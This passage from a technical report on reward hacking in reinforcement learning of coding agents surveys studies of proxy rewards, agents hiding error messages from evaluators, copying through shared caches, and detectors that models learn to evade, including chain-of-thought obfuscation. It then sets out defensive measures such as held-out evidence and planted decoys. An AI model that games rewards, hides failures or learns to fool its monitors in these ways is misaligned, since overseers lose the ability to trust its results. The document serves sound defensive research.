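Their analysis of restrictions is more useful to a training team. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by forbidding activities that compete with it, and should forbid more when performance is harder to measure. The employer may forbid even valuable activities because they would take too much of the worker's time. Engineers can justify hiding a repository's history on similar grounds, even though honest developers use it. The comparison is limited because the worker in their model knows the pay scheme and chooses the best response to it,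 whereas a policy changes only through behaviour it has tried.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents and argue that evaluation covers less of an agent's behaviour as it gains tools. They assume that T tools create at least

T + aT(T − 1)/2

aspects of quality, where a reflects the share of tool pairs that interact. With a = 0.1, ten tools create 14.5 aspects and a hundred create 595. An evaluation that covers one aspect per tool would cover 69% of them in the first case and 17% in the second. Their proof that coverage tends to zero requires spending on evaluation to grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. That may be too pessimistic for recording, since one kernel log can capture file writes by any combination of tools. It is more plausible for judging whether those writes were legitimate. A count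 of uncovered aspects also doesn't show how much harm they could do.

### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a trainer can safely optimise a proxy, meaning an imperfect substitute for the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

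where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two functions. A proxy is unhackable if no change that raises its return can lower the true return.

They give the example of a robot that earns a true reward of 1 each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, but hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans the attic and kitchen, for a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. Policy B cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing, so its true and proxy returns are both 1.2. The proxy ranks B above A, although B cleans fewer rooms on average.

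Language models normally sample their outputs, so they act partly at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A reward that ignores a relevant channel will generally rank some policies differently, so it can be hacked. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

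Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because a single badly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy count as hackable, even if training would never reach it. They recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Blocking a route limits the available policies. If the proxy and the true reward disagreed only about that route, they will rank the remaining policies the same way.

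*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding definition. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, reward hacking occurs only if training on the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. Suppose that in the two-route example the true reward counts only honest passes, and these rise from 30% to 40% of rollouts during training. By this definition no reward hacking has occurred, although 22% of rollouts still copy the answer from the local file. A team that labels individual trajectories would count each of those rollouts as a hack.

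### Feedback from partial observations

A further problem is that a reward model or judge has to guess what happened outside the record. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a human evaluator who sees only part of each trajectory. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and scores the trajectory by G_obs(τ), the return expected under that belief. Standard training on this feedback maximises the average of G_obs(τ) rather than the average true return G(τ).

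In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages by redirecting them. When the log is silent, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a success is worth 10, a skipped installation 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −7, and that half of all attempts succeed. The true average return is 2.5 if the agent shows errors and 1.5 if it hides them. If the evaluator puts the chance that a silent log hides a failure at 20%, it scores a silent log at −1.4, and hiding errors appears to return 4.3. The agent then learns to hide them, and would stop only if the evaluator put that chance above about 71%.

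Lang and colleagues define two types of failure by comparing a policy with the truly optimal one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the policy's returns by more on average, and the policy has a higher apparent return.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the policy's returns by less on average, but the policy has a lower true return.

Hiding the errors is deceptive inflation. Overjustification can occur when a successful installation leaves no message and the evaluator suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent may then learn to produce a verbose log, although the evaluator would rather not read one. A coding agent might similarly spend its turns printing evidence for a judge instead of testing more cases. The definitions of deceptive inflation and overjustification don't refer to the agent's intentions.

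They prove that a policy that maximises the apparent return but not the true return must show at least one of these failures, provided that the truly optimal policy does not maximise the apparent return. The theorem assumes that the same trajectory always produces the same observation, so it doesn't cover a collector that drops events at random. It also applies only to optimal policies and doesn't show how close a particular training run will get to one.

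Allowing for the evaluator's limited view can help. In four small tests, standard training never found the best policy, while a method that modelled what the evaluator could see found it in three. Even a correct model of the evaluator's view may not be enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback can't show how much the evaluator would mind the suppression. One suggested remedy is to combine partial observations, which are easy to collect, with some full ones, which take more effort.

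### Behaviour that no single record shows

Complete records of individual trajectories can still miss a hack that involves several agents. Suppose rollouts on the leap-year bug share a package cache. One agent repairs the function and saves its solution there, and another copies it. The first record contains a write to the cache and the second a read from it. Both events also occur in honest rollouts, so a detector that scores each record separately may miss the copying. It needs a score for the group,

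ψ(o(τ₁), …, o(τₙ)),

and a way to link the write to the read.

If the copied solution passes, the update reinforces copying. The update also reinforces saving the solution whenever the agent that saved it passes, even though saving it did not increase that agent's own reward.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that monitoring software rarely computes measures across agents, and that concurrent actions make it unclear what a correct joint trajectory looks like. METR faced a similar problem when it traced messages between agents in the Hugging Face incident. A trainer can make links between agents easier to find by recording message identifiers and a hash of each shared file. When agents have no legitimate reason to communicate, it is simpler to give each rollout its own cache and block connections between sandboxes.

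### When partial measurement still helps

The argument fails if engineers close the unrecorded routes or make them too difficult to use. In the two-route example, deleting the local copy before training would leave a true rate of 1% if the agent found no third route.

It is hard to make a shortcut unattractive to an agent, because the agent can still attempt the task honestly if the shortcut fails. Suppose honest attempts pass 40% of the time and a search for the hidden file succeeds 30% of the time. If the search uses no turns, an agent that searches first passes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Searching first lowers the agent's pass rate only if it uses so many turns that a later honest attempt passes less than one time in seven.

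*Countdown-Code* (2026) introduced the puzzle environment that Ward and colleagues used. It also tests a training penalty based on whether an attempt was actually a hack. This penalty kept hacking below 20% and preserved legitimate performance. In Ward and colleagues' study, about 26% of attempts contained hacks that their partial detector missed. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies trained different models and 20% is a loose upper limit.

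Some evidence also suggests that blocking a way to cheat during training has a lasting effect. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked attempts to retrieve fixes through Git during both supervised training and reinforcement learning. When the researchers later gave the trained model Git tools, it solved 58.4% of tasks, compared with 61.4% without them. They attribute the lower score to the model's lack of practice in using Git to cheat. They still found 28 cases of the model cheating this way, of which 57.1% passed.

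Partly closing a route can fail for the same reason as partly measuring it. In preliminary experiments for *AuraForge*, agents continued to exploit a repository's history after the researchers hid the commits containing the reference implementation, because the many earlier commits over which the code had evolved were still available. Du and colleagues avoid this by reducing the history to a single commit while the agent works and restoring it before grading. *MiMo-V2.6* removes later commits and isolates the container from the network, but also audits rollouts throughout training in case other routes remain.

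A partial detector can also be useful if its verdict doesn't affect the reward, because the agent then gains nothing by avoiding a flag. Ward and colleagues add two small sets of parameters to the model. Unflagged trajectories update both sets, while flagged ones update only the set that engineers remove after training. In the puzzle experiment, removing that set reduced every kind of hacking to nearly zero, including kinds the detector could not detect. In a version without the loophole, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model. When the researchers updated both sets on every trajectory, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts. The method also used a second training environment without loopholes, which a team would have to build.

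### An inventory of channels

A team can look for gaps by listing what it does about each channel. *One to More, More to One* (2026) provides a model by distinguishing exploiting the verifier from obtaining a leaked solution and giving defences for each. The table below extends this idea to an invented coding trainer. "Rewarded" includes penalties. "Held out" means engineers record the evidence but keep it out of the reward, so they can use it to check what training has done.

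| Channel | Recorded | Rewarded | Blocked | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test results | yes | yes | no | no |
| Edits to test files | yes | penalty | grader restores the tests | no |
| Outbound connections | yes | penalty | all except the package index | no |
| Raw model output | yes | format check | no | no |
| Later Git commits | no | no | removed before the rollout | no |
| Files shared between rollouts | no | no | separate cache for each rollout | no |
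| Hidden test results | yes | no | agent cannot read the tests | yes |
| Reads of installed packages | no | no | no | no |

The row for installed packages has "no" in every column, so an agent could copy a fix from an installed package without affecting any measurement. Blocking all reads of these packages would hinder honest agents, which need to see how a package works. *Maco-RL* instead removes installed copies of the project the agent is working on. The team could then record the remaining reads and hold them out.

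The trainer's cleanup step blocks access to later Git commits, but the trainer doesn't record attempts to reach them, so nobody would notice if the cleanup failed. *One to More, More to One* discards any episode in which the cleanup fails and scans the complete trajectories for attempts to fetch the fix.

Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 coding tasks and found that on 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong patch written from the issue alone passed the hidden tests and earned full reward. No log of files or connections would reveal this weakness in the tests, because an agent can submit such a patch without doing anything suspicious.

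An inventory can list only the channels someone has thought of. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) analyses rewards that omit some of what the designer values, and identifies conditions under which optimising them indefinitely makes the overall outcome arbitrarily bad. It also shows that letting the designer revise the reward over time can lead to better outcomes. A training team should therefore add a row to the inventory whenever a reviewer finds a new channel.

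## Testing whether training has learned to satisfy the detector

When a detector flags fewer rollouts after training, either the agent violates the rules less often or the detector misses more of the violations. The flag rate can't separate the two, because

f = p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR,

where f is the share of rollouts the detector flags, p is the share that contain a violation, and FPR is the false-positive rate. Suppose 20% of rollouts contain a violation, the detector catches 90% of them, and it never flags honest work. It then flags 18% of rollouts. The flag rate falls to 4% if violations become rare (4.4%) or if they stay at 20% and recall drops to 20%. A penalty rewards both changes equally, so a team that uses one has to test which has happened.

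### Three environments with known loopholes

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, November 2026) examines how detectors fail during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments.

| Environment | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The response can replace the function that runs the tests |
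| Medical chat | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | The patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time |
| Biography | Accuracy, writing quality and detail, with detail counted double | Invented facts add detail |

They trained with GRPO for 400 steps, or 200 for biographies, and repeated every run with ten seeds (numbers that fix the order of the data and other random choices). The detectors were a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal states) and a larger language model acting as a judge. The standard penalty equaled the reward for a correct answer.

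For comparison, the researchers measured the model before training, trained it without the loophole, and trained it with the loophole but no detector. They also tested detectors built from the true labels, some with random errors added. In the coding environment, they counted a run as hacking if successful hacks outnumbered correct responses, or if the model had degenerated, solving less than half as many problems as before training. They measured honest performance separately, with the loophole closed.

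Most coding runs still ended in hacking when the researchers penalised whatever the first probe or judge flagged. With the judge, honest performance ended slightly above its starting level but far below that of the model trained without the loophole. With the probe, it ended slightly below its starting level.

### Why accuracy before training predicted little

Before training, two of the judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, performed almost identically on a fixed set of coding responses, with accuracies of 85.7% and 85.2%, and each caught 67% of the hacks. Models trained against them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of problems honestly, respectively. Stronger judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although four judges are too few to establish a rule. Reasoning before answering improved Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

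The pattern of a detector's errors matters as well as their number. Simulated detectors with random errors matched or beat the real ones, even when the simulated detectors were less accurate. The update can reinforce whatever the missed responses have in common, and they have something in common only when the detector keeps making the same mistake.

When a detector's errors are random, its accuracy still affects which behaviour earns more reward. If the detector is right 90% of the time, a successful hack has an expected reward of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. When hacking began to spread, an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, so its expected reward was 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. At 70% accuracy, the expected rewards are 1.4 for a successful hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt. Even so, a simulated detector with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real probe and judge.

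Hacks that the Qwen3 235B judge missed were more likely to include material that made them look legitimate. One such feature appeared in 5% of hacks without a judge and 29% with one. The judge had been instructed to ignore what a response claimed and look at what the response did. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's errors.

Training against one judge also lowered the accuracy of judges not used in training, so a second language model with the same prompt is not an independent check. In the first three seeds, the accuracy of the Qwen3 235B judge on the model's responses fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three unused judges fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The confidence intervals are wide (12 to 48% for the smallest fall), and Wong, Engels and Nanda suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

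### The cost of a stronger penalty

The researchers measured a penalty's strength by dividing its average size by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. Stronger penalties led to fewer hacking runs, with a correlation of −0.65. Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking, so the model could hack without evading them.

However, stronger penalties also changed how the model represented its own responses. The researchers gave the same text to the original and trained models and called the difference in the probe's scores representation drift. A negative value means that the probe rates the trained model's internal states as more innocent. In runs with the probe as a penalty, the model first hacked in ways the probe had never detected, and drift followed once hacking was common. Stronger penalties produced more drift, but the correlation was weak (−0.24).

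The strongest penalty could also destroy useful behaviour. It was proportional to the probe's score, with a maximum twice the reward for a correct answer, and 40% of runs with it degenerated. Suppose, with invented scores, that a failed honest attempt scores 0.2 on the probe, a program that makes no attempt scores 0.03, and both earn 0.5 before the penalty. With a maximum penalty of 6, their rewards are 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 and 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. In a group with no correct solutions, the update reinforces giving up, so the flags disappear because the model stops attempting the task. Overall, only 12 of 670 runs degenerated, and two of those 12 resulted from a different reward design, not a detector.

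Screening drops flagged responses before GRPO calculates the group's average. In the probe runs, it prevented representation drift, but the model could still hack in ways the probe didn't detect. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

Hacking took over in four of ten seeds even when the researchers used the true labels to remove every response that met their definition of a hack. A response counted as a hack only if it replaced the test function and the replacement accepted a wrong solution. Failed attempts therefore stayed in training, as did correct solutions that also replaced the function. The update could reinforce the attempt without training on a successful hack. HACKTRACE's labels for attempts would have covered both kinds of response.

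### A run with no visible hacking

In one run, the probe had a low threshold and initially flagged about 60% of responses. All of these flags were false, because the model never hacked. By step 400, the probe flagged almost nothing. This looked like an improvement, and the run would have passed an ordinary inspection.

In a further test on stored hacks from other runs, the probe caught 89% when it read the original model's internal states and 48% when it read the trained model's. Training had taught the model to avoid false flags, which made the probe less able to catch real hacks later.

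A detector that reads only the trajectory record needs a different test. Its score for a stored record can't change unless someone changes the detector, so the team has to collect new violations from the trained model and see how many the detector catches.

A detector can also look better than it is when it is tested on the same seeds used to build it. The researchers trained another probe on responses from three unpenalised runs. When they repeated those three seeds with the new probe as a penalty, there was no drift. With seven new seeds, drift averaged −0.32, although the penalty still suppressed hacking.

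### Easier tasks and other improvements

Easier tasks reduced hacking even without a detector. All ten unpenalised runs ended in hacking on the standard coding problems, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, compared with six of ten on an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set, and doubling the length of training barely changed the result. This fits the earlier calculation for GRPO, in which the penalty needed to discourage a shortcut grows with the share of honest attempts that fail.

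The researchers applied these lessons to the other environments. They lowered the detectors' thresholds to catch more hacks, used easier tasks, chose a stronger judge, and used the probes for screening instead of penalties. In medical chat, hacking was 22 to 23 percentage points lower than with no detector, which is about the level seen in training without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. That probe caught 68% of the hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during the model's training.

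These experiments used one small model, and the researchers knew every loophole in advance and could label each hack automatically. The model wrote a single response without reasoning or using tools. A coding agent that takes 83 turns has many more ways to cheat, but it also leaves evidence in files and network logs that it can't alter by rewording an answer. The results therefore show ways detectors can fail, but they don't establish how often a detector based on system events would fail.

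### A text detector that failed and a file detector that held

Jiang and colleagues also tried a penalty, with a weight of 10, based on a detector that scored the words in the final files and emphasized words that were rare elsewhere. At first, the detector separated shortcuts from honest solutions with an AUC of 0.96. By step 240, its AUC on the model's passing rollouts was 0.14, so it usually rated shortcuts as less suspicious than honest solutions. It scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. In training, 46% of passing rollouts involved cheating.

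A detector that read the model's internal states and was not used in this reward still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. Training had changed the wording, which the penalty measured, much more than the internal features that detector used. In the judge experiment, the unused detectors were language models reading the same text as the detector in the reward, and they lost almost as much accuracy as it did. A held-out detector should therefore use different evidence from the one in the reward, and preferably a different method.

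By contrast, a baseline penalty in the same study, based on 22 features of the final code and tests, remained effective over those 240 steps. Changing the wording doesn't hide a weakened test from a detector that compares the tests before and after. The result doesn't show that this detector would remain effective in a longer run.

### Which evidence to keep out of the reward

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, is useful held-out evidence because it may reveal why the model acted. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Bowen Baker and colleagues, March 2025) was an early warning against basing a penalty on the chain of thought. According to Wong, Engels and Nanda's summary of the result, penalising hacks that a monitor finds in the reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and instead lead the model to obfuscate its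 reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning from the judge may not prevent training from obfuscating it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026), by Jacob Drori and colleagues, reports that supervising only the output can also have this effect. This could happen under GRPO because a high reward for an innocent-looking output also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. A team that relies on the reasoning to find violations should check it against rollouts known to contain them. If the reasoning mentions fewer of these violations as training continues, the team can no longer treat the lack of a mention as evidence that a rollout is clean.

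The team should also hold out at least one channel that a shortcut would probably affect, such as reads of installed packages or the results of hidden tests. The trainer can't penalise a violation that appears only in held-out evidence, so for dangerous actions it is better to block the action and hold out some other evidence.

People can also undermine held-out evidence by using it to choose between models. Suppose a team has 20 saved models that all hack on 5% of tasks, and tests each on 100 tasks. The chance that a given model shows at most one hack is

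0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 3.7%.

If each of 20 models has a true hack rate of 5% and a 3.7% chance of showing a rate of 1% or less, the chance that at least one shows such a low rate is 1 − 0.963^20, or about 53%. A team that picks the model with the fewest hacks could therefore report a rate of 1% or less when the true rate is 5%. The team needs to measure the chosen model's rate on a final set of tasks that it has not used for any choice.

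### Planting known violations

Ordinary rollouts rarely have reliable labels for hacking. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this problem by planting shortcuts that software can recognise. They wrap an existing environment in a layer that gives the agent extra tools and checks each action against a list of planted hacks. For each hack h, the check is

h(observation, action) = 1 if the action triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise.

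The tests used text games and a simulated file system. A hidden file might contain the answer to a puzzle, or the game's source code might reveal a bug. In two-player games, the agent could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The wrapper needs no model judge to flag an agent that opens a planted file, changes it or submits something derived from it.

Hacking in one channel poorly predicted hacking in another. The model gpt-5.4-mini never opened the hidden solution but exploited the planted bugs in 40% of trajectories, while glm-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% and altered the opponent's input in 5.7%. A team that plants only one kind of shortcut could easily miss the kind its agent uses most.

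The planted tasks should also vary in difficulty, because hacking generally increased as the games got harder. Roth and colleagues also found that forbidding hacks in the instructions reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

For the leap-year trainer, engineers could hide a decoy solution in an installed package, put another at a local web address, and leave an editable test that the grader restores. Each decoy solution should contain a harmless but distinctive detail. If that detail appears in the agent's patch but the record shows no access to the decoy, the record is incomplete. The instructions should state that the decoys are off limits, because an agent may otherwise open an unfamiliar file while simply exploring. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own tests.

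The team can use planted shortcuts to measure how often the agent cheats. To measure a detector's recall, it also needs enough actual violations, which it can get by prompting the trained model to take each planted shortcut. Prompted violations may differ from spontaneous ones, so the team should include both when it can. With 30 violations in a channel, a detector whose recall is still 90% has less than a 1% chance of catching 22 or fewer, while a detector whose recall has fallen to 48% would almost always catch 22 or fewer.

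Engineers should keep these decoys out of training, because the agent may otherwise learn to avoid them while continuing to use real loopholes. The method assumes that the original environment has no other flaws. Roth and colleagues leave its use during training to future work.

### Comparison arms and seeds

An acceptance test compares the penalised model with two others trained on the same tasks for the same number of steps, one without the penalty and one without the loophole.

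The unpenalised arm shows whether there was any hacking to prevent. On the easier coding tasks, four of ten unpenalised runs never turned to hacking. A single run with a useless penalty would therefore have a 40% chance of appearing to succeed, and three such runs would all appear to succeed about 6% of the time.

The loophole-free arm shows how much the model could have learned without exploiting loopholes, but it is hard to build. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a model to audit the terminal tasks they had generated for training agents. Before repairs, it judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% revealed the answer at the start. These are a model's judgements, but they suggest that engineers need to audit and repair the tasks before calling this arm loophole-free.

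Several seeds are necessary because the same settings can produce very different runs. If hacking takes over in 40% of seeds, as it did with perfect screening, an experiment with three seeds will miss it 22% of the time, and one with six seeds will miss it about 5% of the time. Even if none of ten seeds shows hacking, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

The team should measure honest success as a share of all attempts. Roth and colleagues instead report how often agents win the games in which they don't hack, a rate that can rise when agents start hacking the hardest games. Suppose an honest agent plays equal numbers of easy and hard games and wins 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. If it starts hacking in every hard game, the reported rate rises to 80%, even though the agent now wins only 40% of all games honestly.

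### The audit log and the dashboard

These comparisons depend on a log that ties each result to the settings that produced it. Besides the reward components and their code versions, the log should contain the detector's version, raw score and threshold. If someone raises the threshold halfway through training and the log doesn't record it, the resulting drop in flags could look like better behaviour. Held-out results should go in a separate file that the trainer can't read.

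*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists what to check first when a training dashboard shows warning signs. If the reward rises while evaluation results fall, the first steps are to check the reward's components and audit behaviour. In one of the book's examples, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another, the ranking from a 36-example evaluation changed when Verma expanded the evaluation to 500 examples.

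The biography experiment shows why the components need separate lines on the dashboard. Ranked by total score alone, the model that invented facts would have come out ahead of the more accurate one. With accuracy, quality and detail weighted equally, the total rose from 0.96 before training to 1.46 after unpenalised training, while accuracy fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model trained with the improved judge had a lower total, 1.25, but an accuracy of 0.32.

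For the leap-year trainer, the dashboard should plot the flag rate beside the held-out flag rate, the detector's recall on known violations, and honest success with the loophole closed. It should show each seed separately, because an average can hide one run in which hacking became dominant.

### When falling flags mislead

The results below are invented and cover one seed of each arm. The first two rows describe rollouts from the end of training (or from the original model), and the other rows come from separate tests.

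| Measure | Before training | Penalised | Unpenalised | No loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that passed the tests | 38% | 60% | 76% | 52% |
| Rollouts flagged by the penalised detector | 12% | 5% | 52% | 2% |
| Known violations this detector caught | 27 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Legitimate rollouts it flagged | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Rollouts flagged by a held-out detector | 12% | 19% | 48% | 3% |
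| Honest success with the loophole closed | 27% | 31% | 16% | 46% |

In the first row, the penalised model passes the tests on 60% of attempts, up from 38%. The unpenalised model passes even more often, so a higher pass rate isn't evidence of honest work.

In the second row, the penalised model has less than half as many flags as before training and about a tenth as many as the unpenalised model. From these flag counts alone, a team would conclude that the penalty had worked.

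The third row contradicts that conclusion. The detector used to catch 27 of 30 known violations and now catches 6. It still catches 26 of the unpenalised model's violations, so training in general did not cause the drop. The penalised model has learned to violate the rules in ways that the detector misses.

The fourth row supplies the false-positive rate, which allows the team to estimate how common violations really are. Rearranging the equation for the flag rate gives

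p = (f − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

The estimated violation rate is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 11%, before training and (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.20 − 0.01), or 21%, for the penalised model. Violations have nearly doubled while flags have more than halved. The penalised model still has fewer violations than the unpenalised model, for which the estimate is 59%.

The 21% figure is very uncertain. The detector caught only six of the 30 known violations, so its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 39%, which puts the true rate of violations between about 11 and 60%. The calculation also assumes that the known violations resemble the ones the model commits on its own.

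The held-out detector's flag rate, in the fifth row, is a check that doesn't depend on the penalised detector. It rose from 12% to 19%, which supports the conclusion that hacking increased. If it had fallen, the team would have needed people to read a random sample of rollouts before deciding which detector to trust.

The last row shows what the model learned about the task itself. Training without the loophole raised honest success by 19 points, compared with only four for training with the penalty, so the team should reject the penalised model.

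### When to stop training

A team should choose its stopping conditions before it sees any results. For a trainer with 30 known violations per channel, reasonable conditions for pausing a run would be any of the following:

- The penalised detector catches 22 or fewer of the 30 violations in any channel.
- Held-out flags rise while the penalised detector's flags fall.
- Honest success falls at two evaluations in a row, or below half its starting level.
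- A channel that the detector or the held-out check depends on stops recording.

These numbers are starting points for a detector with an initial recall of about 90%. With many channels and frequent tests, a sound detector will sometimes fail the first condition by chance, so the team should repeat the test with new violations before abandoning a run.

If the failure is real, the team should return to the last saved model that passed every check and close the loophole. Retraining the detector on the new hacks may help, but the retrained detector has to pass the same test with new seeds. If the team adds the held-out detector to the penalty because it caught what the other one missed, the next run will train against both, and the team will need a new held-out detector to check the result.
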